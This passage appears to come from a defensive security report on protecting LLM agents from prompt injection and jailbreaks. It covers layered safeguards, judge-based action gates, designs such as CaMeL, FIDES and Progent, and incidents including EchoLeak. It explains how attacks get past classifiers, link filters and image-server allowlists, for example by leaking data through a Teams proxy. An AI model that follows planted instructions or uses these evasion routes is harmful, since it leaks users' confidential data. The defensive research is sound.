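The runs without a safeguard are the baseline. On Vicuna, two such runs succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.620. A correlation that large therefore arises without any defence, because some requests are easier to get answered than others.

The seven safeguards form 21 pairs. Five pairs had a correlation above the baseline, which is the correlation between two runs of the attack on an undefended model. They exceeded it by at most 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094, so Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish any pair from two undefended runs. The 15 pairs without the guard classifier had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, so multiplying their miss rates would badly underestimate how often both safeguards fail. But the experiment gives no reason to attribute these correlations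 to particular pairings of mechanisms. Once the researchers allowed for how easily each request worked on the undefended model, the average correlation among those 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. That fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that failures coincide because some cases are hard for every safeguard.

To test for shared misses, the researchers sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. The early probe and the filter for improbable text blocked none of them, the character statistic blocked 7 and the middle probe blocked 30. The misses of the two that blocked nothing were perfectly correlated because both passed along whatever the model wrote. On its own, that correlation could be mistaken for evidence of a deep shared flaw. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend scoring the undefended model on the same prompts to expose such cases.

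A block rate can also overstate how much a layer protects. The middle probe around Llama-2 blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those prompts would have failed without it. A vendor that advertises a high block rate should be able to show how many of the blocked attacks would otherwise have succeeded.

Of the safeguards, only the guard classifier made a large difference to the automated search. The result changed when the researchers tried a second attack, in which a language model wrote the prompts.

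| Success rate on Vicuna | Automated search | Attack by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 22% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |

The language model made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the automated search, which probably explains why it did worse against the undefended model. Yet it got past the guard classifier about six times as often. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of its attempts still failed against the guard. However, 78% failed with no safeguard, so the 81% figure is weak evidence that the guard helped. This comparison may slightly understate the guard's effect, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts that had worked without one. Even so, a company that had tested this guard only against the automated search would have concluded that it stopped nearly everything.

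### The assembled stack

A company that records each safeguard's failures can estimate how many requests would get past the combined system by counting those that got past every safeguard when each was tested alone. This estimate allows for correlation between failures, so it should be more realistic than multiplying miss rates. It was still too optimistic wherever the experiment had enough successful attacks to tell.

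| Six safeguards, without the guard classifier | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from separate tests | 47% | 1.3% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 57% | 6.3% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% | 5.3% |

Attacks on Vicuna succeeded 2.3% of the time against the full stack, which included the guard classifier, and 3.0% of the time against the guard alone. That difference is too small to mean anything. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than the stronger of its two safeguards alone.

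Some of these stacks let through slightly more than their best safeguard did alone. The differences could be due to chance, and the earlier guarantee against extra misses doesn't apply here because the attacker ran a new search against each stack and two of the safeguards change the model's input.

Those changes led the system to refuse most of the harmless requests it was tested on. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Vicuna alone refused 8 of them. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one safeguard. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. It also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests.

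If the seven safeguards had refused requests independently, overlap between their false alarms would have reduced the total by about 20, to 81. Interactions between the layers more than cancelled this reduction. The system prompt and the voting wrapper alter the text that the model works on, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Ordinary supplier emails look less suspicious than these test requests, so the manufacturer would probably lose fewer of them, but it could not work out how many from its vendors' separate figures.

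### One rule layer and four judges

The safeguards in that experiment are meant to stop harmful answers, but a company that uses an agent may care more about harmful actions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measures the extent to which action gates fail together. The study assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, so each gate must either allow or stop the actions the agent proposes. The 1,119 test actions are each labelled allow, warn or block, and a gate should block 560 of them.

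One gate is a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text. The other four are judges, which are general chat models that read the action and give a verdict. One judge is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the other three are Claude models of different sizes. The results for two of the pairs follow.

| Pair | Miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
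| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Both rows use the same first judge, which misses 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. Of these, the second judge also misses 29 (about half), while the rule layer misses 7 (about an eighth), even though the rule layer is less accurate than the second judge when each is used alone.

To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang converts each result into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, all equally reliable, that would produce the same joint miss rate:

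*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, that is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The two examples work out like this:

- For two judges, *g* is 0.105, so *n* = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 2.96 / 2.25 = 1.32.
- For the rule layer and the judge, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, so *n* = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 4.38 / 2.13 = 2.06.

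Two judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and a rule layer with a judge is equivalent to about two. Across all the pairs, the range was 1.2 to 1.6 for two judges and 1.8 to 2.1 for the rule layer with a judge.

*n* can mislead when the layers' miss rates are very unequal. If one layer misses 53% of dangerous actions and the other 5%, *n* is at least 1.65, even when the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses and so adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the minimum possible *n* beside each result. For the pairs above, this minimum is close to 1, so their scores can be compared fairly.

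Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and its pairings with the other judges came to between 1.26 and 1.43, similar to pairings of models from the same provider. For the manufacturer, buying the guard classifier from a separate vendor may therefore do little to make its misses differ from the model's.

### Escalations and an unrequested model

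The gates could also return the verdict "review", which passes the decision to a person. GPT-5.5 returned it for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the other judges. If reviews count as catches, GPT-5.5 has easily the lowest miss rate of the judges, at 1.4%, but counting them as misses raises its rate to 9.8%, which is ordinary for the group.

This choice changed five of Yang's conclusions. For example, when GPT-5.5 joined the three Claude judges, it appeared to catch 21 dangerous actions that they had all missed, but 8 of the 21 were reviews. The right way to count reviews depends on who receives them. If a buyer at the manufacturer reads every doubtful message before it is sent, a review is a catch whenever the buyer decides correctly. If messages are sent overnight when nobody answers within an hour, most reviews are misses.

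The other surprise was that a different model sometimes answered in place of the one Yang had requested. For one of the judges, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 and sent the actions in 112 batches, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the response field that names the model. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one of the three collections and 32% in another, so a comparison between collections was partly a comparison between models.

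Yang had planned to discard batches from the less common version. That would have left a complete set of verdicts for only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so Yang kept all the batches and also reported results for the two versions separately. The rule layer's errors showed no clear correlation with the errors of either version.

Yang gives no cause for the switches. Anthropic openly makes a similar substitution for another product, Claude Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's safety classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead if the request is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers if it is about biology. A customer can therefore ask for one model and, by design, get an answer from another. Fable wasn't among the judges, so this doesn't explain the switches in the study.

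A different version of a model can perform very differently as a gate. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4 of 379 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a later run, missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. Earlier records for what was supposedly the same Sonnet 4.6 show 38 misses and 6 false alarms, so the way the researchers delivered the tasks probably mattered as well. Throughout, pairs of judges kept failing together, but the rule layer did not fail with them. The overlap between layers seems to be more stable than the miss rates. A company that depends on a particular miss rate has to log which model answered each call, in addition to getting contractual notice of model changes.

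### How far the results reach

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested models from 2023, which are far smaller and easier to attack than those a company would rent today. They studied jailbreaks in a single exchange and did not test prompt injection. Another model graded whether each attack succeeded. One of the researchers checked a sample of difficult cases and counted more successes than the grading model did, but using the human labels did not change the main result.

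The method also works best on weak defences, because measuring correlation requires failures to compare and a safeguard that stops almost everything produces very few. On Llama-2, the undefended attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the baseline correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 across pairs of runs. Testing layers separately overestimated how well the assembled stack would work. This finding is the most likely to carry over to current systems, since it held on both models and has a plausible cause in the way layers interact. The size of the error on a modern system is unknown.

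Yang's judges are much more recent, but Yang didn't test the gates against an attacker who adapted to them. Someone who knew the 174 rules could word a dangerous action so that none of them matched. This would be harder for a supplier, whose email has to lead the model to produce the right wording, than for an attacker who writes the action directly, but nobody has measured how much harder.

The test actions also favoured the rule layer. All three collections come from the project that built the layer, and its developers had tuned the rules on one collection and patched gaps they found with another. The rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions on those two, but 52.9% on the third, which covers cloud services and other areas that the rules were not written for. In such areas, a judge behind the rule layer has to catch about half of the dangerous actions alone, even if the two layers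 fail independently.

Yang then tried 558 risky commands collected by another team. Every layer missed most of them, and for pairs that included a rule layer, the overlap in misses was about midway between complete overlap and what independence would produce. A formal test also failed to establish that the rule layer and the judges are independent. The study supports the weaker claim that the rule layer's errors overlap with a judge's much less than two judges' errors overlap with each other, at least where the rules were designed for the task.

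### Choosing layers and testing the whole stack

Adding a different mechanism helps only if it also works on the attacks that the other layers miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined safeguards that look very different and gained little. Their safeguards mostly had no effect on the attacks they faced. The character statistic, which should have been the most distinctive because it uses no model, blocked fewer than 1% of the prompts. Yang gained a lot by adding rules to a judge, and the rule layer stopped about 87% of the dangerous actions by itself.

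A layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack. Yang added a set of cloud-security rules that lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses. The new rules stopped no additional action in any stack that already had three judges, because the judges had already caught nearly all of those cases. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions, still caught a few that three judges had let through.

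This evidence favours the manufacturer's rule about attachments over a second guard classifier, although Yang tested only rules that match text and says that permissions and similar controls remain untested. There is good reason to expect more from such controls, because the supplier can't get past the attachment rule by rewording an email and has to find a route that the rule doesn't cover. The manufacturer can use attack trees to look for such routes, but not a count of joint misses on somebody else's test cases.

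Both studies recommend choosing candidate safeguards first and then measuring the assembled stack. The manufacturer's team would run the same injected emails through the assistant with every safeguard on, with each one switched off in turn, and with none beyond the model's own training. The last run shows how many attacks would have failed anyway, and the others show what each layer adds. The team should also put a few weeks of genuine supplier mail through the full stack to find refusals that no single layer would cause.

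The number of tests limits what the team can conclude. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of attacks of that kind would succeed. The result doesn't cover other kinds of attack, and this matters because the guard classifier performed very differently against two attacks on the same model. At least some testers should therefore know the defences and be free to adapt to them. The team should also repeat the tests when its logs show that a different model has started to answer.

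## Experiments on designs that put an attacker's goal out of reach

The rule about attachments closes one route for a stolen bid, even if the supplier's email has completely fooled the model. Some researchers have designed whole agents this way. They assume that injected text will sometimes control the model, and arrange the software around it so that a fooled model still can't do what the attacker wants. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with the current kind of language model, so each of their six patterns limits the tasks an agent can do.

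| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the assistant can't summarise anything |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as a number | Misrepresent the attacker's own document |
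| Dual LLM | One model plans and a second one, without tools, reads | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the content that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Inject through retrieved documents, since the pattern targets text from the user |

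The manufacturer could use a map-reduce design, in which the assistant reads each bid in a separate session and ordinary software builds the comparison table. A supplier could still lie about its own price, as it could on paper, but text hidden in its bid couldn't affect how the assistant reads a rival's bid.

### One model plans, another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the two-model design. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. When a task requires reading an email, the privileged model passes that step to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as $ADDRESS and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then request a message to $ADDRESS, and the software fills in the real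 value when the call runs.

Hidden text in the email therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can change the value the quarantined model returns. If that model is supposed to find a supplier's reply address, the text can make it return a different one, and the system will follow the unchanged plan and send the message there.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, closes this gap. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. For a buyer who wants two bids compared, it might look like this:

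```
bids  = open_bids("tender 14")
table = ask_reader("List price and delivery date for each bid", bids)
send_email(to="buyer", body=table)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a successor design, explains that the interpreter tags every value with "capabilities", which record where the value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. Hidden text that fools the quarantined model can at most change the contents of `table`.

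Willison illustrates the difference with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The assistant has to use the meeting notes to identify the document, so someone who can edit the notes can change which one it selects. CaMeL's policy then checks whether Bob is allowed to have that document.

### Where the assistant refuses to send the bid

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a design developed at Microsoft. FIDES suits the purchasing assistant well because it keeps the ordinary loop of one tool call after another. It gives every piece of data an integrity label, either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which can list everyone who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who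 may read both pieces may read the result.

Suppose a buyer asks the assistant to compare bids from two rivals, Supplier A and Supplier B, and to email Supplier A about anything missing from its bid. Supplier A is the attacker and has put hidden text in its bid to request Supplier B's prices.

1. The assistant opens both bids. Both are untrusted. The buyers and Supplier A may read the first, and the buyers and Supplier B may read the second.
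2. The planning model has seen only the buyer's request, which is trusted. To keep it that way, FIDES stores the bids as variables and shows the planning model only their names.
3. The planning model asks a quarantined model to read both bids and draft the email. The hidden text works, and the draft contains Supplier B's prices.
4. FIDES labels the draft as untrusted and works out who may read it: {buyers, A} ∩ {buyers, B} = {buyers}.
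5. The planning model proposes to send the draft to Supplier A. The recipient comes from the buyer's request, so the integrity check passes. The confidentiality check fails because Supplier A is not among the permitted readers, and the software refuses the call.

Step 5 uses an integrity check that Costa and colleagues suggest for messages. It requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but not the body. If the planning model had opened Supplier A's bid itself, everything it proposed afterwards would count as untrusted, and this check would refuse the email too.

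After a refusal, the planning model receives an error message and can try again. A draft based only on Supplier A's bid has the label {buyers, A}, so the legitimate question about a missing delivery date can still go out. The same check also stops the model from putting Supplier B's prices into the wrong email by mistake, with no attacker involved.

The attack tree for the stolen bid included two other ways for prices to leak, and whether FIDES blocks them depends on how the manufacturer sets it up. By default, FIDES checks tool calls but not answers to the user, so a comparison table with a remote image could still leak prices when the buyer opens it. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES can check answers too. The other route is the notes field that the manufacturer exports to suppliers, which is safe only if someone has listed those suppliers among the field's readers.

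Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from untrusted text before it can choose the next step. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a short list, and a policy may then let the planning model act on that answer. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, but an attacker can still cause the quarantined model to give the wrong answer.

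### Permissions for each request

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, leaves the agent as it is and places a check between the agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, for example:

allow send_email when to = "Supplier A"

Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow one, and Progent blocks any call that no rule mentions. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. As the agent works, the model can propose changes. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the set of calls that the old policy *P* allows with the set that the new policy *P*′ allows. If

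A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

then the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not, and Progent adopts it automatically. Any other change needs approval. Injected text may fool the model that writes the policy, but it can't give the agent a new permission unless somebody approves it.

The example rule would let the stolen prices through, because the buyer asked for an email to Supplier A and the rule doesn't restrict the email's body. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. Progent can also enforce a permanent rule that keeps the two bids apart, but somebody has to draw the attack tree first to see that the rule is needed.

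### Results from the designers

Most of these designs have been tested on *AgentDojo* (2024), which provides 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and 629 security cases. Each case pairs an honest task with an attacker's goal and hides an instruction in data that a tool returns. The paper describes its attacks as relatively simple.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o against an attack that names the tools the attacker wants the agent to use. They also added the policy checks to an ordinary agent, which reads everything itself.

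| | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES without checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The checks stop the attacks in both agents, and hiding text in variables mainly recovers some of the lost usefulness. In runs without an attack, with the four environments weighted equally, the ordinary agent completes 84% of tasks, the same agent with checks 42%, and FIDES with checks 50%. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 34 percentage points from the ordinary agent without checks to FIDES. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Many of the remaining failures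 were on tasks that the policy blocks by design, such as banking tasks that have the agent read a file and follow the instructions in it.

The zeros mean only that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo had recorded three successes against FIDES with checks before the researchers corrected its scoring by hand. Across all the agents, the kinds of case they ruled out include attacks that the policy had blocked, actions that the policy permits, and changes to text that did not affect the agent's steps. The researchers also marked as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack uses. That is a fair way to test whether the enforcement works, but a company has no such list of the places where attacks will arrive.

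Shi and colleagues report that Progent, also tested with GPT-4o, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in the number of honest tasks completed. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

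In these runs, the researchers had Progent approve every request for more permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee about new permissions therefore had no effect, and the low rates depend on the policy-writing model mostly resisting the injected text. The attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, few enough that a company could have someone read them.

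### Re-tests in 2026

Other researchers have since obtained less favourable results. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested several of these defences on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models. They also tested their own design, CapLite, so they had an interest in the outcome.

| Average over 15 models | Attacks that succeed | Honest tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.7% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
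| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL failed more safely than Progent. When a model wrote a bad program for CaMeL, the program usually didn't run, so the user's task failed but the attacker gained nothing. On one model, 68% of the programs were unusable. A bad model-written policy for Progent could let an attack through, and this happened on 14 of the 15 models.

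Thirteen of the models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the models a company would normally rent, and Xu and colleagues switched off their reasoning modes. The low completion rates may therefore be poor evidence of how CaMeL would perform on a leading model. Model size is a weaker objection to the Progent result, because larger models did not write safer policies. Within one family of models, successful attacks under Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest to 14.2% on the largest. The larger models followed injected instructions more often, and their policies did not offset this.

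CapLite uses fixed rules instead of asking a model for a policy. The rules sort tools by name and description into those that read and those that change something. The model commits to its list of changes before it reads any outside data, and software then checks that every recipient, amount and destination appears in the user's request. If a recipient appears only in a document, CapLite has to ask the user.

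*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to the defended agent. One classifier had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it. Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent remained effective against the adaptive ones. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user had left the choice of action to a document, as a buyer would by asking the assistant to "do whatever this email needs". A design that takes its permissions from the user's request then has very little information about which actions to allow.

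*INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent and a control modelled on CaMeL on agents that work through a command line. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks on any of five models, with one possible exception among the ten comparisons. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models for which the researchers recorded it. They limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of the two designs. One plausible reason for the poor result is that a command line accepts almost any action through a single tool, so a rule about tool names does little to separate harmful actions from legitimate ones. The purchasing assistant is a better candidate for these designs because it has separate functions for opening a bid and sending an email.

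A filter can look like a better choice than CaMeL because it preserves more of the agent's usefulness. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a filter called PromptArmor preserved 90% of it and CaMeL only 27.5%. Newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference between the two defences may be just two attacks. As far as the results show, the attacks were also not adapted to the defences. A selection of older attacks all failed even with no defence, because the model was recent, so blocking every old attack no longer shows that a defence has any effect with current models.

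### What each guarantee covers

A benchmark can reveal that a design leaks, but the case for trusting the design is an argument that, given certain assumptions, its software cannot make certain calls. These assumptions usually include an honest user, correct tool descriptions and software without bugs. For the manufacturer, the main question is whether the guarantee prevents the assistant from including Supplier B's prices in an email that the buyer asked it to send to Supplier A.

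| Design | What it guarantees | Does it stop this leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM | The model that plans never reads untrusted text | No |
| CaMeL | Every tool call satisfies a policy on where its values came from and who may receive them | Yes, if the policy covers the email's body |
| FIDES | Every tool call satisfies a policy on the labels of its data | Yes, if the labels are right |
| Progent | Every call matches a permitted tool and arguments, and permissions grow only with approval | Only if a rule keeps the two bids apart |
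| CapLite | Untrusted text can't add a change or redirect one to a recipient the user did not name | No, because the body is free text |

CapLite scored perfectly on AgentDojo, but the manufacturer's tender could still be lost. CapLite's guarantee covers only who receives a message, and this attacker is a legitimate recipient.

Even FIDES allows small leaks. It tracks data that moves directly, but an outsider can sometimes infer confidential information from the agent's actions. Suppose the policy lets the assistant act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from both bids, and a buyer tells it to ask Supplier A for a lower price whenever Supplier B is cheaper. The email contains nothing from Supplier B's bid, but Supplier A can infer from receiving it that Supplier B bid less. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid most useful actions after the agent had handled anything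 confidential.

### Objections and replies

People have to write the policies and labels, and they make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent and adds that policy updates based on hostile text may loosen the restrictions. The solver handles the second problem well, provided that somebody reads the requests it flags. The first problem has no complete solution. Yang's rule layer missed more than half of the dangerous actions in an area its rules were not written for, and a model that writes the policy also makes errors. CapLite's fixed rules take less work, and CapLite refuses any tool they can't classify, but the rules don't account for which suppliers compete. Labelling is far easier for a narrow assistant than for every document in a company, because the manufacturer can work out who may read each bid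 from the supplier's name on it.

An attack can also mislead a person without any forbidden tool call, as with the comparison that praises the attacker's own bid. Progent and CapLite leave such attacks out of scope, and the FIDES policies in these tests did not prevent them. Map-reduce offers partial protection, because praise can't appear in a table of separately extracted prices and dates, but it can't protect a written assessment of both bids.

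Permitted actions may also serve the attacker. The assistant has to update supplier records from suppliers' emails, so a rule that only trusted data may change a record would prevent those updates. Costa and colleagues describe a finer integrity label that lists everyone who could have influenced a value. With it, the manufacturer could allow only Supplier B and the buyers to influence Supplier B's delivery date. If a model extracted that date while reading both bids, the label would include Supplier A, and the software would refuse the update. The FIDES experiments used only the simpler trusted-or-untrusted label, so nobody has measured how many honest updates a rule based on the finer label would block.

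The most practical objection is that these designs make systems less useful. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences, partly because it writes long programs. *ReasAlign* (2026), which proposes training the model instead, argues that such designs substantially raise the cost of deployment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, expects the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Tests by Xu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In one model family, the share of unusable CaMeL programs fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as model size increased, but they found no such trend across all 15 models.

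Better models won't let these designs handle every task. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that the designs can't express a task whose steps must depend on untrusted data. FIDES's yes-or-no answers relax this limit a little. In AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues classed only 5% of the office tasks as needing the planning model to see such data, but 43–44% of the banking and Slack tasks. A company can count such tasks for its own assistant before building it. Comparing bids and asking for missing dates mostly follow a fixed sequence, while "deal with my inbox" does not.

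### Use in live systems

It is unclear whether any large product ran one of these designs by late 2026. In August, SC World published an article by a contributor at the security company Sophos, who says that no production-grade version of CaMeL exists and that no mainstream agent program, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, has adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. The contributor doesn't explain how they checked this, and their examples are mostly tools for programmers. A company could also have built such a design into its own assistant without announcing it.

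The published research is at least consistent with limited use of these designs. The results for FIDES, Progent and CapLite come from simulated environments, and Costa and colleagues say they have not optimised FIDES for speed. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two popular toolkits for building agents, and the attack success rate fell to around 1% there too. This shows that developers could install Progent, but it isn't evidence that many have.

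The manufacturer doesn't have to wait for its model provider. *From Models to Services* notes that developers can build these designs on top of commercial APIs. The manufacturer does need to know who wrote each piece of text that the connector returns. Costa and colleagues had the same problem with AgentDojo's tools, which supplied no labels, so they wrote a small wrapper around each tool to add them.

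## Attacks and incidents in deployed systems

Researchers have tested the designs above mostly in simulated offices and banks. Some real attackers and many more security researchers have targeted assistants that companies already use, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. Most of the public record comes from the security researchers' published findings.

### Thirty-six promptware cases

Brodt and colleagues applied their seven-stage kill chain to 36 cases dated from February 2023 to January 2026. For each case they recorded the product, how the attacker's text entered it, and which stages occurred. The averages below are calculated from their counts.

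| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

The second version of the paper gives three different figures for the number of attacks with four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 in the case-by-case table. The table's figure is the better one to use. Fifteen is the number for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

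Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily covered more of the chain, but most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and only three cases date from 2023. The share of cases with at least four stages then rose from 7 of 12 to 15 of 21, which could easily be chance in samples this small. The first five-stage case, a worm called Morris II that makes email assistants copy its text into their outgoing mail, dates from March 2024, and no later case has had more than five stages.

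The choice of cases may also have affected the trend. Brodt and colleagues call the cases prominent but don't explain how they selected them. According to their reference list, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported 12 of the 36 cases. Ben Nassi, one of the review's four authors, co-wrote the research behind three others, all of which are among the nine cases with five stages. The growth in stages therefore partly reflects what a few researchers set out to demonstrate.

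The paper defines each stage but gives no procedure for deciding whether a case includes it. The paper counts four stages in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The "privilege escalation" is Copilot combining outside email with internal documents, although the paper defines that stage as jailbreaking. The "persistence" is the email sitting in a mailbox until a search retrieves it. A stricter reader could count only two stages, entry and theft. In another case, Reprompt, the persistence lasts only one session, although the definition requires it to carry over between sessions. The number of stages is therefore a poor measure of how sophisticated an attack is.

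Most of the 36 are researchers' demonstrations. One exception is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024 somebody persuaded it to hand over about $47,000, but this was part of a public contest that invited people to try. The review is good evidence that these products were open to attack and that data theft was the most common result, but it can't show how often criminals attacked them.

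### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security company's research group, reported that an outsider could steal that data by sending one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public material, without reproducing the attack.

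The attacker didn't need access to Copilot. When an employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, its search would retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents. The email contained instructions for the model to put the most sensitive information it could find into a web address in its answer. When the employee's browser displayed the answer, it requested that address, which sent the data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that covered many everyday office topics.

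The attack had to get past several safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it was meant to do | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep emails with hidden instructions away from the model | The email read like a request to an employee and never mentioned an AI assistant |
| The model's own training | Keep the model from obeying text in retrieved documents | The model obeyed it |
| Link removal | Strip links to outside sites from answers | The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but not an equivalent one |
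| List of permitted image servers | Stop the browser loading images from unknown servers | The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request |
| Source references | Show the employee which documents an answer used | The email asked the reader not to refer to it, and the model complied |

The safeguards did make the attack harder. The researchers' first version worked only if the employee clicked a link. They replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically, but the list of permitted servers blocked it. They then found a SharePoint service on the list that could pass the request on, but only after the employee accepted an invitation. Finally, they used the Teams service, which could pass the request on without that step.

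Each safeguard failed for its own reason, so this was not correlated failure in the statistical sense. The link filter and the list of servers have little in common with a classifier or with each other. The researchers could study each safeguard, find a gap and move on to the next. Even if the miss rates measured on ordinary attacks had been independent, they would have been of little use for predicting how often such a patient attacker would succeed. Two of the safeguards were deterministic and worked exactly as written, but their rules left out important cases.

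Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The CVSS formula described earlier gives 7.5 for the easiest possible attack when the only harm is a serious loss of confidentiality. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, and because it ran both Copilot and the Teams service, it was better placed than any customer to look for traces of them.

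### The choke point in EchoLeak

The attack is easy to write as a tree with "obtain internal data through Copilot" at the root:

leak = SAND( email arrives, email and private data share one input, model obeys, OR( clicked link, image through SharePoint, image through Teams ) )

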